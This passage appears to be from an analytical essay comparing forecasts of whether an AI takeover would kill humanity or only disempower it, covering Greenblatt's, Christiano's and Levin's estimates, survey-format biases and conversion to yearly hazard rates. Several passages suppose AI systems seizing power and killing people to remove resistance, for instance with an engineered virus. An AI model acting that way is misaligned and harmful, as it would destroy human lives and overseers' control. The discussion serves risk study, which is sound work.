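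In the comments, Greenblatt gives about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake. He gives about a 75% chance that trade would be enough, if AI systems take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one applied, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the 75% is conditional, so these figures imply a somewhat lower total.

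Someone who dismisses trade altogether, but keeps the 35% for kindness and the 15% chance that the motive fails, would put the chance that people survive industrial expansion at about 30% instead of 72%.

Even if trade is possible, it might not protect people. One commenter suggests that another buyer might want frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo, and gives trade less than a 50% chance of preventing something like death. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would regard as nearly as bad as being killed. They also disagree about whether being uploaded without consent should count as survival if the person later accepts it.

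A reader of the copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would have even a slight reason to spare people. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences learned in training. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with this estimate raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to almost 90%. This one input could therefore explain most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and people who expect a takeover to kill everyone.

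Greenblatt also became more pessimistic during the discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%. If he meant extinction from industrial expansion alone, as his wording suggests, his total for extinction given takeover would be a little over 30%.

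### The case for near-certain extinction

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They say the book's title is a warning and doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that they will die, even though a doctor might just save them. They don't give a percentage there, so the 95% in the example above is only a stand-in for their view.

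Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems don't care about them at all and use the world's resources for other ends. Greenblatt agrees with this conditional claim. The dispute is over how often systems that take over would have no reason to keep people alive, whether their own or one provided by someone else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes almost the opposite position to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that even slight goodwill from AI systems would probably leave humans alive and comfortable with relatively few resources, but permanently without control of the wider future.

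Even if keeping people alive would take few resources, an AI system might kill them if doing so helped it win. One commenter argues that a system only a little stronger than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. On this view, the most dangerous systems would be strong enough to try a takeover but too weak to ignore human resistance. Greenblatt points out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for their leaders. Critics reply that coup leaders need people to rule, or foreign buyers for their exports, while an AI system with enough robots may need neither. This reply weakens the comparison with coups, but not Greenblatt's earlier example of a system that gathers power gradually and never benefits from mass killing.

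### Few deaths or almost everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin doubts that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. In 2026 he gave a 29% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone or leave a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover.

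Levin expects people to fight back if AI-driven industry begins to ruin the planet. Either they would win early, or the AI system would kill them all to remove the threat. He also argues that defences fail suddenly once they are overwhelmed. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. If power grids, factories and hospitals all failed, an engineered disease or self-building robots could kill the remaining people far more easily. Some AI systems might not weigh the pros and cons at all, since current ones sometimes misbehave in erratic or openly malicious ways.

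He compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Most accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forces in a crash don't respond to the passengers, whereas an AI system could stop killing once people no longer threatened it. In the discussion of Hutchinson, a forum user called Linch similarly found a death toll below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one of 35%.

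This disagrees with Greenblatt less than it seems to, because his 35% is an average over many possible futures. A 35% chance that nearly everyone dies, combined with a 65% chance that nobody does, would give the same average without any future in which 35% of people die. However, Levin does calculate a higher overall toll, with a takeover killing about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

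The 89% seems to depend on a questionable step. It is what results if all takeovers fall into Levin's first two categories, and those in the middle category kill half of humanity on average:

(29% + 8% × ½) ÷ (29% + 8%) ≈ 89%

But a takeover could also kill fewer than 1% of people. If 6 of Levin's 63 percentage points were for such takeovers, the average would fall to 77%. The extinction share is also unclear, because his 29% includes outcomes in which people survive in captivity, which count here as disempowerment rather than extinction.

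### Other people's separate figures

In 2023, Christiano published separate probabilities for AI takeover and for deaths from it. He gave takeover a 22% chance, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from more advanced systems that AI builds later. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over, which is close to Greenblatt's average death toll.

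Christiano said his figures refer to the death of more than half of humanity, so 50% is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction given takeover. He added a 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of powerful AI.

His highest figure was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same ten years. It combines three things:

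- 22% for AI takeover, whether or not people survive
- 9% for further extinction risk, which he assumed was about the same as the chance of most people dying for other reasons
- 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments

Christiano gave a 20% chance of most humans dying from any of these causes, so quoting his 46% as a probability of extinction more than doubles his estimate. He also warned that his answers change from day to day, and that a 50% might be 33% or 66% at another time.

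MacAskill gives humans a higher chance of survival. In his reply to Hutchinson, he put the chance that humans would still exist after 2100 if AI disempowered them at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more, which leaves less than a 50% chance of extinction by then, and perhaps 20% or less. His condition is broader than Greenblatt's, since he thinks people would be fairly content with most forms of disempowerment, and his period is much shorter. Both differences should lower his extinction figure, so he may not be more optimistic than Greenblatt about a hostile takeover. In 2025 he had also put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, adding that the figure depended on what one meant by the term.

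A 2.6% estimate from the same debate belongs to Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. It comes from a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he later debated on the podcast Doom Debates. Adelstein multiplied five probabilities, each of which assumes the earlier steps have gone badly:

- 90% that someone builds superintelligent AI agents
- 30% that current training methods fail to make them safe
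- 30% that better methods fail too
- 40% that people do not shut AI down after a near miss
- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

The review describes its 2.6% result as the chance of extinction in one place and the chance of "killing or disempowering everyone" in another. The figure includes both outcomes because the last step of the estimate does. Applying Greenblatt's 25% would give about 0.7% for extinction alone. Adelstein gave a further chance of about 8% that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. That figure also combines the two outcomes, but Greenblatt's 25% cannot be used to separate them because it applies only to takeovers by misaligned AI.

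In a 2026 discussion of the safety leaders' survey, Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's estimate for extinction given a takeover gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in that period that leads to extinction.

The table compares what each person expects if AI takes over:

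| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction within 300 years | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | About 50% |
| Christiano | More than half of humanity dies | About 50% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | About 89% |
| MacAskill | Extinction by 2100, if AI disempowers humanity | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Overwhelmingly likely |

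### An estimate from historical comparisons

All of these people reasoned mainly from how AI systems might behave. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff instead looked for reference classes, which are sets of past or present cases that resemble the event being forecast. Forecasters often start from how frequently something happened in such cases, then adjust for what is different this time.

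He estimated the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, and separately the share of humanity's resources that it would control. The averages were about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for control of resources. The table gives his weighted averages over 50 years for each class:

| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
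| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly dominant species. About half of the world's large animal species died out after humans arrived. He also divided that share by eight, the number of great ape species, because the other apes have not caused extinctions. This gives about 6% for a typical great ape. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives about 0.1%. He then adjusted for time, assuming AGI would act much faster than early humans did.

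For inventions, he had to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. He started from a standard statistical assumption, known as a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* threatening inventions and no human extinctions, it gives the next one a probability of

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Ten such inventions would give about 4.5%, and 50 would give about 1%. The answer therefore depends heavily on which inventions someone considers threatening.

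The method of averaging matters even more. An ordinary weighted average of the classes gives 3.75% for extinction, while a geometric average of the odds, which is much more sensitive to very small estimates, gives 0.03%. Freitas-Groff reports both and describes the exercise as rough. Some of the arithmetic also seems to be wrong. For example, the average share of the economy that AI would control is given as 30.5%, but the lowest estimate in that average is 34.3%.

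The overall results suggest that AGI is more likely to take control than to cause extinction. The comparison with other species does not support this, because its figures for extinction and control of resources are about equally high. The gap comes from the other reference classes, such as governments' share of spending and the share of work that machines could do, neither of which involves anyone losing power permanently.

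Control of resources is also a share, not a probability. A figure of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AGI takes everything, or a certainty that it gets a fifth. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control in his sense could be good for humanity. He expects the total risk of extinction and permanent disempowerment to lie somewhere between his two ranges. Dividing his ordinary average for extinction by his ordinary average for control gives 24%, very close to Greenblatt's 25%. The match is a coincidence, because the same division with his geometric averages gives about 0.1%.

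## How the form of a question changes the split

Freitas-Groff's figures imply an extinction share of 24% or about 0.1%, depending only on how he averaged them. The wording of a question and the format of the answers can also change the share, even when nobody's views about AI have changed. Psychologists have measured some of these effects, but mostly for events far more likely than human extinction, so their experiments are a better guide to the direction of a distortion than to its size.

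### Naming the parts of an outcome

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but people tend to think the longer version more likely. Psychologists call listing the cases "unpacking". The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw more attention to ones they already knew.

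Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The rest saw a list that named three more diagnoses. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" averaged a total of 69% on the long one. That left less probability for the two original diagnoses, and the average for gastroenteritis, one of the two, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

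In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the averages added up to 164%. With only two outcomes, the total was close to 100%. Medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay or a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%.

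If AI forecasts behave the same way, separate questions about extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe will produce a higher total than one question about all three. Finding the probability of disempowerment by subtracting extinction from a combined figure is then likely to overstate extinction's share. Suppose people give 5% to "extinction or disempowerment", but 4% to each outcome when asked about it alone. Subtracting the 4% for extinction from the 5% leaves 1% for disempowerment, which makes extinction's share 80%, while the two separate answers imply a share of 50%.

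Unpacking can also favour the outcome that is split into the most entries. The eleven-outcome survey had three entries for extinction, two for very low well-being and one for a fall in population, so unpacking should have raised extinction's share, but the survey shows little sign of the effect. The sceptics' estimates for the six bad outcomes added up to almost the same total as their direct estimate for all six together, and the concerned group's added up to less than their direct estimate.

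Adding detail to a question doesn't always raise the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of an event had no effect on its estimated probability and that listing unusual ones lowered it. A question about extinction that mentioned only an exotic weapon might therefore get a lower estimate than one that mentioned no cause.

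Giving each outcome its own answer line may affect forecasts more than naming the outcomes in the question. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*, describe a study in which people estimated the chance that a business school other than Wharton would top the next magazine ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and two other rivals in the question didn't raise the estimate, but giving each rival a separate answer line did. By analogy, the phrase "extinction or disempowerment" should have little effect on a single estimate, while asking for two estimates could raise the total.

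### Drift towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen attribute the effect of listing outcomes separately to a habit they call partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend partly on how the researcher drew the categories.

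Even specialists give different probabilities when a question divides the same possibilities differently. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of forecasting, to assign probabilities to five ranges for the society's membership in five years. Half of them saw only one range above 1,000 members, and their median probability of passing 1,000 was 12%. The other half saw four ranges above 1,000, and their median was 27%.

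The effect is weaker when people know more about the subject. In one study, business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year in each of four ranges. Values of 4,000 or below made up one range in one version of the question and three in the other. For the Jakarta index, which most of the students knew nothing about, the median estimates for 4,000 or below were 25% and 75%, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%.

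A simple model makes the size of the drift easier to see. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the person's own assessment and a starting belief about the categories. If that starting belief is equal shares among *n* categories, then

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × own assessment + *w* ÷ *n*

where *w* is the weight on equal shares. The decision analysts' two medians fit a weight of 25% and an underlying assessment of about 9%. The weight is 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta.

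Now suppose someone privately gives extinction 1%, disempowerment with survivors 3%, a survivable catastrophe 6% and none of these 90%. If a survey lists all four outcomes, the model predicts these answers:

| Weight on equal shares | Extinction | Disempowerment | Survivable catastrophe | None | Extinction's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 6.4% | 88.7% | 13% |
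| 25% | 7% | 8.5% | 10.8% | 73.8% | 27% |

The drift raises the estimate for the rarest outcome by the largest proportion, so it inflates extinction's share in forecasts by people who think extinction is much less likely than the other disasters.

The prediction changes if respondents must assume that an AI catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among the three kinds. Each answer then moves towards a third. If an even split gets 25% of the weight, someone who privately gives extinction a 5% share would answer 12%, and someone who gives it 90% would answer 76%, so the two would seem to disagree less than they do. Clarke and colleagues' survey of causes may show this pattern, since the median answers for its five named scenarios were almost equal and respondents had little confidence in their answers.

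The model also limits how large the drift can be, because nobody can give a category less than *w* ÷ *n*. In the eleven-outcome survey, the sceptics' median for accidental extinction was 0.01%, so at least half of them must have put a weight of at most 0.11% on equal shares. By the same reasoning, the limit is 5.5% for at least half of the concerned group. These respondents had spent weeks on the subject. AI Impacts' five-way question had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which only rules out weights above 25% for half of its respondents.

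Wording can suggest categories even when a question doesn't list any. In an experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, students in Chicago estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. The median estimate was 30% with that wording, and 15% when the question was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, while the second suggests seven days. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a mostly successful replication of this line of research with 603 Americans.

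Partition dependence may help to explain why mean answers to AI Impacts' combined question were higher than those to its question with five outcomes. The combined question asks for one probability, which suggests two possibilities and pulls answers towards 50%. The question with five outcomes pulls the answer for each outcome towards 20%.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of question format on extinction forecasts in its work with the public. When it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

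In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

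The institute changed two things at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the drop. People usually see odds used for tiny chances, as in lotteries, and percentages for larger ones, as in elections. "One in a thousand" may also sound like a large risk of extinction to someone who thinks 0.1% sounds small. But the examples could have lowered answers whatever the format. One forum commenter proposed testing this by showing one group the same rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

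A critic argued that the high estimates of AI risk might be an artefact of the percentage format, and that specialists are also susceptible to such effects. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of its experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but argued that even if it were a thousand times weaker, switching formats would still divide the estimates by several hundred.

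The tournament's results support the institute's employee on superforecasters. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from giving tiny probabilities. The employee's case is weaker for the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, who often chose round numbers such as 5% and 10% and had far less time to think. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had recommended that organisers give forecasters a way to express very small probabilities and practice at judging those below 1%. A direct test of question formats would settle the dispute. The institute has since said that it is testing formats within its expert panel, but the answers it has published do not yet resolve the question.

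The format of a question changes the split only if it affects the two outcomes unequally. In the public's answers, AI accounted for 40% of extinction risk in the percentage format (2% out of 5%) and 50% in the odds format. AI's share changed little, even though the estimates were more than half a million times lower in the odds format.

Extinction's share of AI catastrophe could be especially sensitive to the form of the question, because extinction is the rarer outcome. A person might privately give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and extinction a 0.01% chance, but answer only in whole percentages and feel that zero would be wrong. They would write 2% and 1%, raising extinction's share from 0.5% to 50%. Taking the catastrophe figure from a percentage survey and the extinction figure from an odds survey could instead make the share too low.

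### Medians that do not add up

Even perfectly considered answers can give a misleading split once someone summarises them. Here are three invented forecasters, whose outcomes exclude one another:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Survivable catastrophe | Total | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2% | 17% | 20% | 5% |
| Ben | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| Cara | 4% | 30% | 6% | 40% | 10% |
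| **Median** | **4%** | **2%** | **6%** | **20%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **4.3%** | **11%** | **8%** | **23.3%** | **32%** |

The medians for the three outcomes add up to 12%, but the median total is 20%. Extinction's share of the total is therefore 20% if we divide its median by the median total, and 33% if we divide it by the sum of the medians. The median of the forecasters' own shares for extinction is 10%.

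The best remedy is to calculate each person's share before taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI's share of total catastrophic risk in its 2026 panel and got 67% under rapid progress. Dividing the published medians, 10% by 15%, also gives 67%, but the example of the invented forecasters shows that the two methods can give different results. Calculating extinction's share of AI risk the same way would require both answers from each person, which the tournament collected.

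The median share describes a typical opinion, but an economist calculating expected losses needs something else. It treats a person who gives catastrophe a 0.001% chance the same as one who gives it 50%. A calculation of losses should usually divide the mean probability of extinction by the mean total, which gives 19% for Ana, Ben and Cara. This ratio is an average of the individual shares in which people who see more risk count for more:

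mean of *E* ÷ mean of *T* = sum of (*T*ᵢ ÷ sum of *T*) × (*E*ᵢ ÷ *T*ᵢ)

Here *T* is each person's total for the three outcomes. The difference can be large when the people who expect extinction also have the highest totals. Suppose one person held the adversarial collaboration's median views for the concerned group and another held those for the sceptics. Extinction's share would average 33% across the two people, but extinction would make up 50% of their pooled risk.

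Means can also mislead, because a few extreme answers can dominate them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that medians in the tournament were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But that result concerns single questions, and it doesn't show that the ratio of two medians is accurate.

The split also depends on how the forecasts are summarized. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* uses geometric means of the tournament forecasts, which multiply the answers together and take a root, giving small answers more influence. It leaves out zeros, because a single zero would make the mean zero. On this measure, AI accounts for about 40% of the yearly risk of extinction up to 2100. In the same analysis, the 5th percentile forecast, which is lower than about 95% of the others, is 7.4 times as high for extinction from nuclear weapons as for extinction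 from AI, although the superforecasters' medians put AI about five times higher than nuclear weapons.

### What counts as caused by AI

Forecasting questions connect a disaster to AI in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 forecasts describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. Its 2023 study counted an outcome if judges believed it would not have happened without recent AI developments. These phrases cover different events, as a few examples show:

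| Event | Directly caused by AI | Would not have happened without AI | Related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill a fifth of humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists with no training use AI to design a deadly virus | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Two countries fight a nuclear war over access to AI chips | No | Probably | Yes |
| A natural pandemic spreads faster because of AI-written rumours | No | No | Yes |

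The wording doesn't affect whether the takeover counts, but it does affect whether the other three do. Since a war or pandemic is more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, broader wording mostly adds partial catastrophes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, including a 3% chance of extinction. If changing the wording to "related to AI" adds another 6 percentage points, only 0.2 of them for extinction, extinction's share of the total falls from 50% to 27%, even though its probability rises slightly, from 3% to 3.2%.

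The test of what would have happened without AI requires judges to imagine a history that never occurred, even though it looks the most precise. If two countries were already close to war, judges might decide that AI affected only when the war began. Once AI is part of most laboratories, armies and power grids, almost any disaster would have unfolded differently without it.

### Combining slow and rapid progress

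A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress tells an economist little without the chance that progress will be rapid. The expert panel considered three scenarios for 2030, so a single forecast would need three weights:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(slow) × *r*ₛ + *P*(moderate) × *r*ₘ + *P*(rapid) × *r*ᵣ

Each *r* is the risk of catastrophe in that scenario. The panel's 2026 median forecasts for 2100 are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The weights seemed to be available from the panel's first surveys in 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

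In November 2025, readers pointed out that the panel had not given these probabilities. It had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. An answer of 23% was therefore a forecast of a scenario's share of the vote, which can differ from its probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may think victory almost certain.

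A forecast of the vote can differ from the forecaster's own probability in either direction. If *p* is the probability that progress will be rapid, *a* is the share of panellists who would say so if it were, and *b* is the share who would say so if it were not, then

expected vote = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An expected vote of 23% equals *p* only in special cases, such as when the panel is certain to vote correctly. Otherwise, *p* is 16% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, about 5% if *a* is 85% and *b* is 20%, and 33% if *a* is 70% and *b* is zero.

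Some panellists may not have answered the question as written. The descriptions of the scenarios took up most of three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Anyone who thought they were being asked for the probability of rapid progress would have given that instead, so the average may mix answers to two different questions.

The scenarios caused disagreement too. A critic thought even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, while some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. Panellists had to choose the closest scenario even if they expected progress to be slower than the slow one or faster than the rapid one.

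The institute asked experts to forecast the panel's vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts. Its researchers also trusted the panel's collective judgement more than that of any single member. One of them responded to criticism of the report by saying that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings, and that the criticism had no large effect on the results. Still, by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixed the description, but the institute still had no probabilities for the scenarios themselves because it hadn't asked for them. One critic suggested asking for both the probability and the expected vote in future.

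Using the votes as weights anyway would give moderate progress a weight of 49%. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 would then be between 3.8% and 7.8%, depending on whether moderate progress is as safe as slow progress or as dangerous as rapid progress. The votes also date from 2025, and panellists might now expect faster progress.

The weights affect extinction's share of the total risk as well as the total itself. Suppose the only two scenarios are slow and rapid progress, with the panel's risks of 2% and 10%, and that extinction makes up 5% of the risk under slow progress and 40% under rapid progress. If rapid progress has a 5% chance, extinction's overall share is 12%. If it has a 50% chance, the share is 34%. The panel has published no extinction forecasts for either scenario, so the extinction shares of 5% and 40% are guesses.

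### Which distortions matter most

No study has measured all six effects on the same forecasts. A rough ranking by how far each could move extinction's share is still possible:

1. **Answer format** could change the share a hundredfold or more, if people cannot express small probabilities or if a researcher mixes percentages with odds. The danger is greatest in quick surveys and for people who think extinction very unlikely. Using one format for every outcome removes part of it.
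2. **Partition dependence** could multiply a small share several times over. It probably matters much less for forecasters who know the subject well, and a survey can test for it by giving different lists to random groups.
3. **Aggregation** can change the share by a factor of three or more when forecasters disagree as much as they do about AI. Unlike the other distortions, researchers can correct it after the survey has ended, provided that they have each person's answers.
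4. **Scenario weights** could plausibly double or triple the share, but the overall figure can never fall outside the range of the shares in the separate scenarios.
5. **Attribution** could halve the share by adding wars and pandemics to the total. It hardly affects a forecast limited to AI takeover.
6. **Unpacking** probably matters least when one survey describes every outcome in similar detail. It becomes more serious when someone subtracts an extinction forecast from a combined forecast that came from a different question.

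## Turning forecasts into a yearly risk for each outcome

Even without these distortions, an economist would have to convert a forecast from a probability by some date into a hazard, or yearly risk, before using it. The conversion is simple algebra when there is one outcome and its risk is steady, but with several outcomes it requires more information than any published forecast contains.

### From a probability to a rate

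Suppose the hazard is a constant *h* per year. Over a very short time Δ, the chance of escaping disaster is 1 − *h*Δ. Multiplying these chances together over *T* years, with Δ as short as possible, gives exp(−*hT*), where exp is the exponential function. If a forecaster puts the probability of disaster by then at *P*, the chance of escape is also 1 − *P*, so

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 5% chance within 100 years works out at 0.051% a year. Dividing 5% by 100 gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut gets worse as the probability rises. For a 50% chance within 100 years it gives 0.5% a year, and the correct figure is 0.69%.

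When a forecaster gives probabilities for two dates, *P*₁ after *T*₁ years and *P*₂ after *T*₂ years, the hazard between them is

*h* = ln[(1 − *P*₁) ÷ (1 − *P*₂)] ÷ (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

This counts only the futures in which the disaster has not happened by the earlier date.

A probability with no date can't be converted into a yearly risk. The same rule applies in epidemiology, where *Cancer outcomes research* says that anyone reporting a risk must state the period it covers. An undated 5% could mean 0.5% a year for about ten years and then nothing, or 0.05% a year for about a century and then nothing. It can't mean a constant yearly risk that lasts forever, because any constant risk above zero makes the disaster certain eventually. Two of the three versions of AI Impacts' combined question have no date, so they can't be converted.

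### Dividing the rate between outcomes

Medical statisticians often study patients who could die of several causes but will die of only one. They call these competing risks. In a standard guide to the subject, Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, define a separate hazard for each cause: the rate at which people fail from that cause, among those who have not yet failed from any. For AI, these are the outcome-specific hazards. If only one outcome can come first, they add up to the total:

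*h* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

The probability that outcome *k* comes first, and does so within *T* years, is

*P*ₖ = ∫ *h*ₖ(*t*) × *U*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *T*

Here *U*(*t*) is the chance that none of the outcomes has happened by time *t*. When the hazards are constant, the integral simplifies and gives

*h*ₖ = *h* × *P*ₖ ÷ *P*

where *P* is the probability that any of the outcomes happens. An outcome that makes up a quarter of the probability therefore makes up a quarter of the hazard. For the period between two dates, the increases in *P*ₖ and *P* take the place of the totals.

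Skipping this step and applying the single-outcome formula to each outcome separately can overstate the probabilities. Putter and colleagues show this with data on 329 men in Amsterdam who had HIV, looking at whether AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus appeared first. When they analysed each event as if the other merely ended the observation early, the probabilities after 13 years were 57% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%. The correct figures were 41% and 38%.

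The single-outcome formula's error is small when the competing hazards are small, according to *Competing risks as a multi-state model* (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, 2002). They are small in most AI forecasts. For example, the tournament experts' 3% forecast for extinction by 2100 becomes a yearly risk of 0.039% with the single-outcome formula and 0.041% with the correct one.

Outcome-specific hazards have a more serious limit when used to evaluate policy. They describe a world in which every danger is present, so they don't show what would happen if someone removed one. Statisticians have argued about this problem since Daniel Bernoulli asked in 1760 how ending smallpox would change death rates. Putter and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that removing one risk leaves the others unchanged for parts of a machine, but rarely for people. The assumption seems just as doubtful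 for AI. A treaty that prevented takeovers by slowing AI development would probably also reduce the rate of AI-designed pandemics, so an economist can't set one hazard to zero and leave the others as they were.

### Rates from the tournament and the panel

Subtracting the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts from its catastrophe forecasts leaves catastrophes short of extinction, so that the two outcomes exclude each other. The table converts the medians that Hadshar reports, treating the periods as 8, 20 and 50 years long:

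| Hazard per year | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: extinction | 0.0025% | 0.056% | 0.042% |
| AI experts: other catastrophe | 0.041% | 0.183% | 0.112% |
| **AI experts: total** | **0.044%** | **0.239%** | **0.153%** |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0071% |
| Superforecasters: other catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.035% | 0.021% |
| **Superforecasters: total** | **0.0013%** | **0.036%** | **0.028%** |

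The experts' total hazard is more than five times as high in 2030–2050 as in the 2020s, and then falls by about a third. The superforecasters' total also falls after 2050, but their extinction hazard rises almost fivefold. A model that treated extinction as a fixed share of their total would show the risk of extinction falling after 2050, although their forecasts imply that it rises.

Using a single rate for the whole period loses even more detail. The experts' 12% by 2100 equals a constant 0.164% a year, which would imply a 1.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but they forecast 0.35%. For extinction, a constant rate implies 0.33% by 2030, about 16 times the 0.02% they gave. A constant rate also understates the total hazard between 2030 and 2050 by almost a third.

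The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave its catastrophe forecasts about four and a half years before the end of 2030. They convert as follows:

| Hazard of AI catastrophe per year | 2026–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |

Under rapid progress, the yearly risk is at its full level from the first few years and halves after 2050. Under slow progress, it more than doubles after 2030, then falls. The rates in the first column depend on exactly when the forecast period ends. If panellists took "by 2030" to mean the start of that year, the rapid-progress rate would be 0.29%.

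These yearly risks cover catastrophe as a whole. The panel gave no extinction forecast, so the risk of extinction under rapid progress could be anything from zero to the full 0.2% a year.

### What a steady rate hides

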